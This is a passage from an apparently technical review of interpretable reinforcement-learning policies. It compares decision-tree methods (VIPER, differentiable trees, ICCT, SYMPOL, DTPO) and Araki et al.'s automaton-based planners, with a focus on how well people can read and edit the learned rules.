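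Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, measured the difference on 13 small tasks. Their method searches for the tree with the highest return among all trees up to a given size, rather than copying a teacher. It treats this search as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem that has efficient solvers. Some variables specify the threshold in each node and the action in each leaf. Others, written x(s, a), measure how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The solver maximizes the sum of rewards weighted by x(s, a), under two main constraints. The frequencies must be consistent with the environment's transition probabilities, and x(s, a) must be zero unless the tree chooses a in s.

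Vos and Verwer limited the trees to seven tests and eight leaves. In eight of the 13 tasks, a tree of this size came close to the best possible return. In one of these tasks, a robot has to cross a three-dimensional grid with some dangerous cells. A tree needed 68 tests to reproduce the optimal policy exactly, but one with seven tests performed equally well.

They also gave VIPER the same size limit and a perfect teacher. The table shows selected results after up to two hours of computation, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy without a size limit scores 1.

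| Task | States | VIPER | Vos and Verwer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional grid | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In the XOR task, the right action depends on two features, and neither is informative without the other. CART chooses one test at a time, so it has trouble choosing the first test. In the frozen lake task, an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The teacher often goes through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER uses some of its eight leaves to copy what the teacher does there. But the small tree can't reproduce the rest of the teacher's route, so it never reaches that part, and it has too few other leaves to avoid the holes on the left.

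*SPOT* (2025), which also optimizes trees directly, calls this problem the imitation gap. The best small tree may behave quite differently from the best policy overall, so copying the best policy can be the wrong goal. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) also looks for small trees in a formal model of the task. Silva and colleagues instead train trees directly by gradient descent.

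The unused leaves in VIPER's tree for the frozen lake can mislead an editor. They look like rules of the policy, but changing them has no effect because the agent never reaches them. The optimal trees have the opposite weakness. States that the policy doesn't visit contribute nothing to the sum that the solver maximizes, so they get whatever action suits the visited states in the same leaf. If an edit sends the agent into the right-hand part of the lake, VIPER's unused leaves would at least contain actions learned from the teacher, while the smaller tree, though easy to read, may not have a sensible action there.

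Vos and Verwer's method also needs a complete model of the task and slows as the task grows. It proved that its tree was the best possible in seven of the 13 tasks, but it did much worse than VIPER on tic-tac-toe, the largest. None of this shows that Atari Pong has a perfect tree with, say, 50 nodes.

### Large trees that only a machine reads

Arguably, a person doesn't need to read the whole tree if a program can verify it. Bastani and colleagues aimed for this kind of verification, and later work has taken it further. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees that nobody would read in full, with about 1,800 tests per agent at a maximum depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a maximum depth of 20.

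The reply is convincing when the person can state what they want as a formal property. The heating rule is one example, and the 88 corrections show that even a tree with thousands of nodes can then be edited. The reply is less convincing when the person only knows that they dislike something the agent does, because they first have to find the leaves responsible, which may be spread across the tree. Verification is also harder when the property concerns a whole episode. Bastani and colleagues proved such properties only for trees with 31 nodes or fewer, and for the 769-node tree they checked robustness at five states.

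Another option is to simplify a large tree and test each change. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves, built with a method from Kohler and colleagues' work on tree policies written as programs. Their most successful procedure counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the policy again. If the return falls too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half. Danesh and colleagues cut branches from the Atari machines in a similar way, but working in batches requires many fewer test runs.

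Ringer and Tokic found that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for a high return, so an editor can't assume that a rule is unimportant just because the agent seldom uses it. An emergency rule, for example, might apply only once in a hundred episodes but decide the outcome of that episode.

The limit of 1,024 leaves was too low for some tasks. On the half-cheetah task, the distilled tree's return was 5,023, while its teacher's was 8,898. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree had almost 5,000 leaves, and its return was within about 4 percent of its teacher's, though that teacher was weaker.

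In other tasks, pruning worked well. Ringer and Tokic reduced the cart-pole tree to six leaves without loss. For a version of Lunar Lander, the average return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32 leaves. The later cuts may have removed rules that no longer fitted the rest of the tree. But part of the recovery could be chance, because the returns of individual landings had standard deviations between about 90 and 165. With this much variation, someone who changed a single leaf would need many test landings to tell whether the change had helped.

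## Rodriguez, Silva et al.: decision trees trained by gradient descent

VIPER needs a trained neural network to copy in order to build a tree. Silva and colleagues, whose work Araki and colleagues cite as Rodriguez et al., train the tree directly, without a network.

Rodriguez, Silva et al. train a differentiable (smooth) decision tree, then convert it into a crisp one. People read the crisp tree, but only the smooth tree was trained, and the two can behave quite differently.

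### How a smooth tree chooses an action

In each node, Silva and colleagues replace the hard test with a formula that Suárez and Lutsko proposed in 1999 for learning from fixed data sets:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(β·x − φ)))

Here β contains a weight for every feature, so β·x is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The threshold is φ, and a sets how steep the transition is. The value of μ is close to 1 when the sum is far above the threshold, close to 0 when it is far below, and exactly 0.5 at the threshold.

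The smooth tree then follows both branches at once and mixes the results. With one node and two leaves, the probability of taking action a in state s is

π(s, a) = μ(s) × p₁(a) + (1 − μ(s)) × p₂(a),

where p₁ and p₂ are the action probabilities stored in the two leaves. In a deeper tree, each leaf counts in proportion to the product of the weights along its path.

Silva and colleagues train the tree by policy gradient, which changes its parameters θ by

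Δθ = α Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(sₜ, aₜ).

The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and Aₜ is the discounted reward that the agent collects from step t onward, so actions followed by a lot of reward become more likely. The change in a node's threshold is proportional to μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 at the threshold and only about 0.01 when μ is 0.99. A hard test is a smooth test with infinite steepness. Its μ(1 − μ) is zero on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient would give no direction in which to move the threshold.

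### One node, two policies

Suppose μ is 0.55 in some state. The first leaf gives the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second leaf gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The smooth tree takes the first action with a probability of 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.54, which is close to an even chance. A hard test would send this state to the first leaf, where the first action has a probability of 0.9. Silva and colleagues' conversion also replaces each leaf's probabilities with its most likely action, so their crisp tree would always take the first action in this state.

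The two trees can even differ in their most likely action. If the first leaf's probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.4, the smooth tree takes the first action with probability 0.375, but the crisp tree still always takes it.

The smooth tree is hard to edit because every leaf affects every decision, at least slightly. Suppose a person starts from the original leaves and changes only the second, so that it also gives the first action a probability of 0.9. In our state, the smooth tree's probability of taking the first action rises from 0.54 to 0.9, even though the crisp tree never uses the second leaf there.

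Training spreads its changes in the same way. If the agent takes the first action in this state and then receives a reward, the gradient for the second leaf's probability is about 82 percent (0.45/0.55) as large as the gradient for the first leaf's.

Steeper nodes reduce the problem. When the weighted sum is 0.2 above the threshold, μ is 0.55 with a steepness of 1 and 0.88 with a steepness of 10. But training adjusts the steepness to improve the smooth tree's return, and a blurred boundary may give a higher return than a sharp one.

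### What the conversion discards

Silva and colleagues turn a smooth node into a readable test by keeping the feature with the largest weight, dropping the others and dividing the threshold by that feature's weight. For example, a node with weights of 2 and 1 for two features and a threshold of 1 becomes a test of whether the first feature exceeds 0.5.

In a state where the first feature is 1 and the second is −3, the weighted sum is 2 − 3 = −1. This is well below the threshold, so with a steepness of 1 the smooth node gives the "true" branch a weight of only 0.12. But the crisp tree takes that branch, because the first feature is greater than 0.5. Making the smooth node steeper would increase the disagreement.

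The conversion keeps the feature with the largest weight, which may not be the most influential one. If the first feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from −10 to 10, the conversion would still keep the first, even though it changes the weighted sum by at most 2 and the second can change it by up to 20.

The 2019 version of the paper adds a penalty during training to limit this loss. The penalty shrinks all the weights in a node except the largest, and takes effect only after the smooth tree performs well.

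A person can still edit the crisp tree, but as with a distilled tree, the edit changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent uses the crisp tree to choose its actions.

### How much return the conversion costs

Silva and colleagues tested their method on cart-pole, Lunar Lander, a wildfire-tracking task for drones, and a small battle in the computer game StarCraft II. It matched or outperformed a neural network on all four, and the crisp trees' average returns were up to seven times those of a decision tree trained in a single batch.

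The 2019 version compares the best crisp tree with the best neural network on three control tasks. The tree's return was 33.2 percent better on Lunar Lander, the same on cart-pole and 2.4 percent worse on Acrobot. In the StarCraft battle, the conversion cut the parameters from 336 to 15, but reward fell slightly and scores varied more.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found much larger losses. They trained smooth trees and converted them using Silva and colleagues' approach. They compared the results with trees distilled from neural networks and with their own method, SYMPOL, which trains an ordinary tree without any conversion. The table shows average returns from five training runs per method.

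| Task | Smooth tree | Crisp tree made from it | Distilled tree, up to eight levels | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −75 | −80 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −124 | −221 | −150 | −57 | 241 |
| Mountain car | −4 | −10 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −854 | −323 | −191 |

The conversion also reduced performance in simple grid worlds. In one where the agent must find a gap in a wall of lava, the return fell from 0.953 to 0.381.

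Marton and colleagues summarise the loss with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Values above 0.8 count as large. They got 3.126 for the converted trees and −0.019 for SYMPOL when they compared the policy they had trained with the one they finally ran.

The two groups may disagree over cart-pole largely because they chose their trees differently. The 2019 researchers converted the tree after every episode and compared peak scores, so they could pick a moment when the conversion happened to work well. Marton and colleagues tuned the smooth trees for the return they earned before conversion, and converted them afterwards. Their figures probably better reflect how the crisp tree performs if nobody checks it during training, while the 2019 figures show that good crisp trees can appear during training.

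### A study of people reading the trees

Silva and colleagues also tested whether people could use the crisp policies by giving 15 participants a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network as decision aids. A rule list is a tree in which the "true" branch of every test leads straight to an action, so a person reads it from top to bottom until a condition applies.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about each model, such as "I understand the behavior represented within the model" and "The model's logic is easy to follow", from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree). Silva and colleagues also measured how efficiently people worked with each model. Participants found the tree and the rule list more helpful than the network and worked more efficiently with them. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

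The researchers had planned to give participants their actual cart-pole network. Although it had no hidden layers, it was exceptionally complicated when written out as a decision aid, so they used a much simpler version. The decision tree's advantage over a real network is therefore probably larger than the study measured.

The study measured how people read and followed a policy, but nobody had to change one. Following a tree requires reading only the path that applies to the current situation, so the results provide little evidence about how well people could edit a tree.

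Some parts of the trees in the paper could mislead an editor. Two of the tests in the full cart-pole tree lead to the same action whatever the answer, so changing their thresholds would do nothing. Many rules in the Lunar Lander list can never apply because earlier rules cover every case. The StarCraft tree also has an unused section, and its units only move south or west. According to the 2019 version, the units can't communicate, so they stay together by never moving in opposite directions. All three units run the same tree, so adding a "move north" rule for one situation would change it for all of them, and the group could split up whenever the units observed different things.

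### Keeping the tree crisp during training

The obvious remedy is to train the tree in the form people will read. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* by converting the tree at every training step instead of once at the end. They call the result an interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT).

When an ICCT chooses an action, each node uses only the feature with the largest weight and sends the state down one branch. To update the parameters, the method calculates gradients as if both choices had been smooth, using the same straight-through estimator that Koul and colleagues used for their rounding step. The return always comes from a crisp tree, and only the direction of each update is approximate.

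ICCTs produce continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Each leaf contains a fixed value in the simplest version and a small linear formula in others. The table shows average returns over five training runs. The smooth trees in the first column are Silva and colleagues' trees, adapted to continuous actions.

| Task | Smooth tree | Same tree after conversion | ICCT, fixed value in each leaf | ICCT, two features in each leaf | Largest neural network |
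|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000.0 | 5.0 | 984.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 226.4 | −451.6 | 192.4 | 258.4 | 298.5 |
| Lane keeping | 464.7 | −43,526.0 | 374.2 | 458.5 | 478.2 |
| Ring road, one lane | 120.9 | 68.1 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.7 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1,248.0 | 664.5 | 1,271.7 | 1,280.4 | 1,011.9 |
| Figure-eight road | 1,033.2 | 322.9 | 1,003.8 | 1,088.6 | 1,104.3 |

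The drop from 1,000 to 5 on the inverted pendulum probably happens because the crisp tree can't mix the forces in its two leaves. If those forces are 3 and −3, the smooth tree can produce any force in between, such as 0.3 when μ is 0.55, but the crisp tree can only apply 3 or −3. An ICCT with fixed values needed 32 leaves to reach 984.

Comparing trees of the same form and size tests the training method more fairly. On the pendulum, a two-leaf tree with full linear formulas and 13 parameters scored 84 when Paleja and colleagues made it crisp only after training, and 1,000 when they kept it crisp throughout.

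The paper also claims a 33 percent advantage over neural networks on the multi-lane ring road. That figure matches a comparison with the average of three networks of different sizes. The best of the three scored 1,239.5, about 3 percent less than the two-feature ICCT. This is still a good result for the tree, which has 205 parameters compared with that network's 3,266.

Linear formulas make the leaves harder to edit. In one leaf of a Lunar Lander tree, the side engines' thrust is 9.8 times the lander's angle minus 0.5. A person can see that reducing 9.8 would make the lander correct its tilt more gently, but not how far they can reduce it before the lander tips over. Paleja and colleagues concede that end users may find continuous outputs hard to interpret.

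### SYMPOL and a fault that its tree revealed

SYMPOL also uses hard tests when it chooses actions and the straight-through estimator when it learns. Marton and colleagues write the tree as a sum over its leaves. They multiply each leaf's action by a product of test results, each 0 or 1, so only the leaf that the state reaches contributes to the sum.

Hard tests make training less stable, because changing a test near the top of the tree can change the path of many observations at once. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increases the batch size at the same rate. The trees start with 255 nodes, and Marton and colleagues reduced them to an average of 50.5 by removing redundant paths.

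Small trees are still limited even without the conversion gap. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL's return of −57 was better than the other trees' but far below the neural network's 241.

One experiment by Marton and colleagues shows how people currently use a readable policy that turns out to be wrong. In a grid world called DistShift, an agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal, which is always in the top right corner during training. SYMPOL solved the task, but its tree showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, and had no general way of finding the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

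The researchers repaired the policy by retraining it with the goal and lava in random positions, and the new tree solved the randomised versions. Editing the old tree by hand would have been difficult, because it contained no wrong rule that a person could reverse, and searching for a goal in an unknown place needs several rules that work together. Reading the old tree was still useful, since it showed the researchers what to change about the training.

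### DTPO: a new tree at every update

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid calculating gradients through the tree at all. Their method, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected.
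2. For each state in the data, work out how the action probabilities should change to increase the return.
3. Fit a new regression tree, which predicts numbers, to these improved probabilities.
4. Replace the old tree if the new one does better on the training objective.

The gradient only determines the targets in step 2, so the tests can be hard from the start. The leaves still contain probabilities, and Vos and Verwer eventually round each leaf to its most likely action, which could cause a smaller version of Silva and colleagues' problem. To guard against this, they test a rounded copy of the tree every ten iterations and return the best one, so they select the policy in the form that people will read.

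With at most 16 leaves per tree, DTPO scored 494 on cart-pole and VIPER scored 367. The network that VIPER copied scored only 306 itself. On a pendulum task, VIPER did better, scoring −207 to DTPO's −628. VIPER's tree had the same size limit, so DTPO's low score there reflects a weakness of its search rather than a limit of small trees.

### What happens to an edit when training resumes

Further training could adapt the other rules to an edit, but it could also undo the edit. Paleja and colleagues say people could edit the thresholds in their trees but don't test this, and Silva and colleagues leave training a tree set up by experts to future work. Still, the way each method updates its tree suggests what might happen.

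With Silva and colleagues' method, training can't continue from an edited crisp tree. Its tests have no gradient, and it always takes the same action in a given state, so training can't reveal whether another action would be better. The person has to transfer the edit to the smooth tree, where it may have a different effect. For example, in the node with weights of 2 and 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 4 changes the crisp test to "the first feature exceeds 2". If the first feature is 1 and the second is 3, the crisp test is false, but the smooth node still favours the "true" branch because the weighted sum is 5.

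Further training may undo even a correct edit. Silva and colleagues analysed a tree for their row of four cells, starting from the best possible threshold of 2.5, and calculated the values at which training would stop moving the threshold. Q-learning, which trains the leaves to predict returns, had five such values, only one of which was 2.5. Policy gradient had one, at about 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting cell. This is why they recommend policy gradient.

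A person who set the threshold correctly by hand could therefore expect policy gradient to leave it roughly where it was. But if they moved it to 3.5 for a reason the reward doesn't reflect, so that the agent walks from cell 3 to the end of the row, training would push it back towards 2.5. To keep an edit that goes against the reward, they would have to change the reward too.

Another weakness of SYMPOL and ICCTs is that the displayed tree leaves out some of the parameters that training changes. Each SYMPOL node stores a weight and a threshold for every feature but displays only the feature with the largest weight. Suppose a node has a weight of 0.51 for position and 0.49 for velocity, and a person changes the position threshold. If the next update reverses the two weights, the node will test velocity against a threshold the person has never seen. The person could delay this by making the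 position weight very large, but Marton and colleagues shrink large weights during training so that nodes can switch features more easily.

DTPO doesn't keep any nodes from one update to the next. The new tree learns only from what the old tree did in the states it visited, and Vos and Verwer warn that the method can forget behaviour if there is too little data. Suppose someone adds an emergency rule that applies in one in 100 episodes, and each episode lasts 200 steps. A batch of 10,000 steps then covers 50 episodes. The chance that none of them contains the emergency is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, so the next tree would probably have no trace of the rule.

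One way to protect an edit is to exclude it from training. Vos and Verwer describe a 2020 method by Likmeta and colleagues in which experts determine all the tests and gradient descent adjusts only the leaves. This preserves the experts' tests, but training may change the actions they wrote. If a person freezes only an edited leaf, training can still change the tests above it until different states reach that leaf. To protect the whole rule, they would also have to freeze every test on its path, including the one at the top of the tree, which all the other rules share.

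A rule added at the top of the tree, like the one that repaired the toy Pong tree, has only one test on its path. A person could freeze that test and its action and let training adjust the whole old tree below it, using a reward that suits the new rule. With DTPO, they would keep the rule outside the tree and refit only the tree.

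## Araki et al.: an automaton placed inside a planner

Decision trees and extracted machines store an action for every situation, so a person who edits one rule has to work out which other rules no longer fit. Araki and colleagues instead store the rules of the task in a small automaton. Their policy also includes a map of the environment and a planner that uses both to compute a route. When a person changes the automaton, the planner computes a new route.

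### The map and the automaton

The environment is a grid in which the robot can move to any neighbouring cell. A proposition map, M, gives the one proposition that is true in each cell. In the lunchbox task, a robot arm has to pack first a sandwich or a burger, then a banana. The propositions are a (it has picked up the sandwich), b (the burger), c (the banana), d (it has dropped what it was holding into the lunchbox), o (obstacle) and e (empty). The planner only has to get the arm to the banana's cell, because a pre-programmed routine does the grasping.

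The automaton reads the proposition of each cell that the robot enters. In the starting state S0, a or b leads to S1. From there, d leads to S2, then c leads to S3, and then another d leads to the goal state. An obstacle leads to a trap state, which the automaton never leaves.

The planner works with pairs, each consisting of a grid cell and an automaton state. The lunchbox grid has 18 × 7 cells and the automaton has six states, so there are 756 pairs.

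### Logical value iteration

Value iteration is a standard planning method that starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly improves it using the values of neighbouring states. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) writes this calculation as the layers of a convolutional neural network, so that gradient descent can train the planner along with the rest of a policy. Araki and colleagues use one copy of this planner for each automaton state and link the copies through the automaton. They call the result logical value iteration, and it repeats three updates:

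Q(s, f, a) ← R(f) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, f)

V̂(s, f) ← maxₐ Q(s, f, a)

V(s, f) ← Σ TM(f′ | f, M(s)) V̂(s, f′)

Here s is a cell, f is an automaton state, and a is an action. R(f) is the reward for being in automaton state f, γ is the discount factor, and T gives the probability that the action takes the robot to cell s′. The first sum runs over all cells s′ and the second over all automaton states f′.

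The first two updates are ordinary value iteration within one automaton state. The third uses the automaton's transition table, TM, which gives the probability of moving from f to f′ when the proposition in cell s is true. If a cell changes the automaton's state, this update gives the cell the value it has in the new state. For example, the sandwich's cell in S0 takes its value from the same cell in S1, where the robot is already holding the food.

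### A corridor with three cells

Suppose a corridor has a in cell 1, nothing in cell 2 and b in cell 3. The robot moves left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. It has to go to a and then to b, so a moves the automaton from S0 to S1, and b moves it from S1 to the goal state G. Every other symbol leaves the automaton's state unchanged. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the robot receive a reward of 0.1 at every step in G and nothing elsewhere. The value of being in G is then 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1.

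The values spread backwards from the goal. If the robot enters cell 3 in S1, the automaton moves to G, so the third update gives V(3, S1) = V̂(3, G) = 1. Going right from cell 2 is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and going right from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

In S0, entering cell 1 moves the automaton to S1, so V(1, S0) = V̂(1, S1) = 0.81. Going left from cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and going left from cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. Going right from cell 2 is worth only 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590, so the robot goes left.

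Now a person decides that reaching b is enough, even if the robot hasn't been to a. They change one entry in the transition table so that b leads from S0 to G instead of back to S0. The planner recalculates V(3, S0) as V̂(3, G) = 1. Going right from cell 2 is now worth 0.9, compared with 0.729 for going left. The table shows the best action in each cell and its value.

| Automaton state | Cell 1 (a) | Cell 2 (empty) | Cell 3 (b) |
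|---|---|---|---|
| S0 before the edit | left, 0.729 | left, 0.729 | left, 0.656 |
| S0 after the edit | right, 0.81 | right, 0.9 | right, 0.9 |
| S1 before and after the edit | right, 0.81 | right, 0.9 | right, 0.9 |

The automaton reads a symbol only after a move, so a robot that starts in cell 3 after the edit pushes against the wall once to register b. The edit reverses the robot's direction in all three cells of S0 and changes nothing in S1. The two states now have the same values because it no longer matters whether the robot has been to a.

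In a decision tree, changing only the action in cell 2 would have left the robot moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3. Here the planner also changes the action in cell 3, so no one has to notice that it needs changing.

Reversing the order of a and b takes four changes. In S0, b must lead to S1 and a must lead back to S0. In S1, a must lead to G and b must lead back to S1. The planner then reverses the direction in every cell of both states. If someone changes S0 but forgets S1, the planner adjusts the route to the inconsistent rules without correcting them. The robot goes to cell 3, pushes against the wall to register b a second time, and finishes without visiting a.

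An edit's effect can also spread only so far, because the network repeats the three updates a fixed number of times and each round carries a value only one cell further. If an edit makes the shortest route longer, in steps, than the number of rounds, the robot's starting cell will get no information about the goal unless someone adds rounds.

### Learning the automaton with and without labels

In 2019, Araki and colleagues trained the planner and the automaton on demonstrations by an expert, a shortest-path program with access to the rules. During training, a "logic oracle" supplied the automaton's state at every step. The network learned to predict the expert's next action and the next automaton state, and it learned the transition table from the second task.

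Araki and colleagues argued that such labels are often easy to get. A self-driving car, for example, can use GPS to tell whether it has reached home or school. But a year later, in 2020, they wrote that providing the labels is almost the same as knowing the automaton in advance, and they developed a method that doesn't need them.

Unlabelled demonstrations still contain evidence about the automaton. In the corridor, an expert in cell 2 moves left before it has visited *a* and moves right after it has, so the automaton must have at least two states.

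The 2020 method treats the automaton as the hidden part of a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state changes over time and affects what we observe. The model assumes that the data arose as follows:

1. Draw the number of automaton states, a transition table and a reward for each state.
2. Compute a policy from these with logical value iteration.
3. At every step, draw an action from the policy, move the robot, read the proposition in its new cell and update the automaton.

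Training infers the tables and rewards that best explain the demonstrations. It uses variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

Many tables could explain the same demonstrations, so Araki and colleagues build in assumptions, called priors. Each proposition should lead to one next state rather than a mixture of states. Obstacles should lead to the trap, empty cells should leave the state unchanged, and the robot should receive a positive reward in the goal state and a negative one in the trap.

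Another prior comes from the order of the propositions. If the robot crosses an empty cell, reaches a, crosses another empty cell and reaches b, the demonstration becomes the string "eaeb". Araki and colleagues arrange the frequencies of such strings in a Hankel matrix, with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. The entry in row "ea" and column "eb" is the frequency of "eaeb", and so is the entry in row "eae" and column "b".

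Beginnings that leave the automaton in the same state have the same possible continuations, so their rows are multiples of one another. The number of independent rows, called the rank, therefore gives the number of states. Spectral learning splits the matrix into two smaller factors of that rank to get approximate transition weights. In practice, Araki and colleagues try several numbers of states, and the error falls by a factor of ten or a hundred when they reach the correct number.

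Spectral learning can't provide any information about obstacles, because experts never step on one and so the strings never contain an o. But the paths contain some information about obstacles, since the expert takes detours around them.

*Additional Investigations of Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2020) reports results for seven tasks and compares them with those of an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. An agent counts as successful if it follows all the rules of the task in new, randomly arranged environments.

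| Task | Grid | Demonstrations (automaton / LSTM) | Success with the automaton | Success of the LSTM | Hours to train the automaton model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 8 × 8 | 500 / 15,000 | 99.97% | 64.00% | 1.35 |
| Three goals in order | 8 × 8 | 600 / 10,000 | 99.33% | 98.90% | 4.04 |
| Four goals in order | 8 × 8 | 500 / 10,000 | 99.99% | 98.55% | 5.89 |
| Lunchbox | 18 × 7 | 500 / 9,000 | 99.94% | 82.44% | 3.94 |
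| Cabinet | 10 × 10 | 550 / 6,000 | 100% | 89.58% | 33.24 |
| Driving | 14 × 14 | 500 / 6,000 | 100% | 58.60% | 13.77 |
| Dungeon | 12 × 9 | 800 / 6,000 | 100% | 0% | 179.97 |

Of the first three tasks, the LSTM does worst on the two-goal task because that grid has more obstacles. The comparison shows how much the built-in planner and priors help with learning, but it isn't relevant to editing because an LSTM has no rules for a person to change.

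### Edits to the kitchen, the lunchbox and the cabinet

In a 2018 workshop paper, Araki and colleagues first edited a model for a robot that fetches milk and then cereal. They swapped the two items in the learned transition table, and the robot completed the new task in 99.80 percent of trials without further training. The same model trained on demonstrations of the new task succeeded in 99.70 percent. On a second variation of the task, the edited model succeeded in 97.80 percent.

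Araki et al. made the same changes to the comparison network that passes values between automaton states with a convolution instead of planning with its transition table. It succeeded in only 6.30 and 1.10 percent of trials. This is the only experiment in this line of work that edits a competing model, and that model is a variation on their own design.

Araki and colleagues then tested edits on a Jaco, a robot arm with six joints and a three-fingered hand. A motion-capture system converted the positions of the hand and the objects into grid cells, the planner computed a path on the grid, and separate software moved the arm along it. The model had learned its automata from simulated demonstrations. The arm attempted each version of the task 20 times.

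| Task | Version | Change to the automaton | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunchbox | Sandwich or burger, then banana | None | 20 |
| Lunchbox | Sandwich, then banana | In S0, the burger leads back to S0 | 20 |
| Lunchbox | Burger, then banana | In S0, the sandwich leads back to S0 | 19 |
| Lunchbox | Banana, then sandwich or burger | Banana swaps roles with sandwich and burger in S0 and S2 | 19 |
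| Cabinet | Check the lock, then get the key if needed | None | 20 |
| Cabinet | Get the key, then check the lock | Changes in S0, S2 and S4 | 17 |

All five failures were mechanical, such as the hand dropping an object or losing its grip on the key. The edits always produced the intended plan.

The lunchbox edits were easy because the automaton's states are general. S1 means "holding something that belongs in the lunchbox", so Araki and colleagues didn't have to change it when they moved the banana to the front. The same edit would have required more changes if the automaton had used separate states for holding a sandwich and holding a burger, as it might have if the two needed different handling.

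The cabinet edit needed more care. The editor knows that the cabinet is locked and wants the robot to get the key before checking it. In S0, Araki and colleagues made the key lead to S2 and the check lead to the trap, so that the robot wouldn't check first. In S2, they made the check the next goal instead of the key. In S4, they had to make the key lead to the trap so that the robot wouldn't go back for it after the check. This last change is easy to miss because it affects a later stage of the task, and the planner can't make it for the editor.

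### The red light

An edit can also correct a fault that came from the demonstrations. Araki and colleagues considered a driving model trained partly on drivers who run red lights. When the car meets a red light, the automaton moves to the "red light" state with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it stays in the initial state and so ignores the light. Araki and colleagues changed these two entries to 1 and 0.

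Araki and colleagues tested each version 1,000 times. The car ran 9.88 percent of the red lights before the edit and none after it. Nobody had to find the bad demonstrations or retrain the model.

The first figure is almost exactly the 10 percent in the table, which is useful to someone editing it. The driving automaton has a single entry for red lights, whatever street the car is on, while the same fault was spread over 88 leaves in the distilled tree for a building's heating.

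The new table requires zero violations, because a probability of 1 means the automaton can't ignore a red light that it receives as a symbol. The experiment doesn't test what happens if the car's sensors miss the light, a failure that no change to the automaton could fix.

### Learned rules that differ from the intended ones

The driving automaton in this test has separate states for the red light and the left lane, as the researchers intended. When Araki and colleagues learned the driving rules without state labels, they got a different automaton, in which the car can't reach the goal state until it has passed a green light.

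This happened because every demonstration included a green light on the way to the goal, so the model could not distinguish between a signal that allows the car to proceed and a place the car has to reach. A red light leads to a copy of the initial state with a lower reward, and the car waits there only because it needs the light to turn green before it can finish. The model still followed the rules in every test run, so the problem did not show up in its success rate.

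The mistake would matter to someone editing the automaton. On a route without traffic lights, the car could reach its destination without the automaton registering it. An editor might fix this by removing the green-light requirement, so that arriving is enough. But the requirement also makes the car wait at red lights, so removing it could make the car drive through them unless the editor added a proper red-light rule at the same time.

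The learned automaton also differed from the intended rules in the dungeon task. The agent has to collect four keys that open four doors, and the intended rules forbid, for instance, going through door A before the agent has key A. The learned automaton instead contains a fixed sequence: key A, door A, key D, door D, key B, door B, key C, door C, goal. This sequence solves every test dungeon because the layout allows only that order.

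Suppose someone replaces door D with an open passage. The intended rules would let the agent walk through, but the learned rules still require it to visit door D before it can make further progress. Since no cell has the door D proposition any more, the agent can never finish. The editor can fix this by letting key D lead straight to the next stage, but first they have to recognise that the automaton contains a sequence rather than rules about keys.

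Araki and colleagues found both differences by reading the tables, which is good evidence that people can interpret them, although these readers knew the intended rules and had designed the method. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) lists finite automata of this kind among the "complex outputs" of earlier methods, and prefers short logical formulas. The automaton learned for the dungeon has 11 propositions and nine states besides the goal and the trap, so a reader has 99 state-proposition pairs to check.

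Most of those combinations never occurred in the demonstrations. The 2020 method helps by showing how much evidence supports each transition, and the columns without data are nearly blank. In the 2018 version, Araki and colleagues found unexpected transitions in the dungeon table, all of them where the model had no examples to learn from. Such unsupported transitions are harmless until an edit sends the agent into those situations. The same is true of the missing transitions in the machines extracted from Atari policies, but in Araki et al.'s table an editor can name the situation and fill in the entry.

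### What a person has to supply

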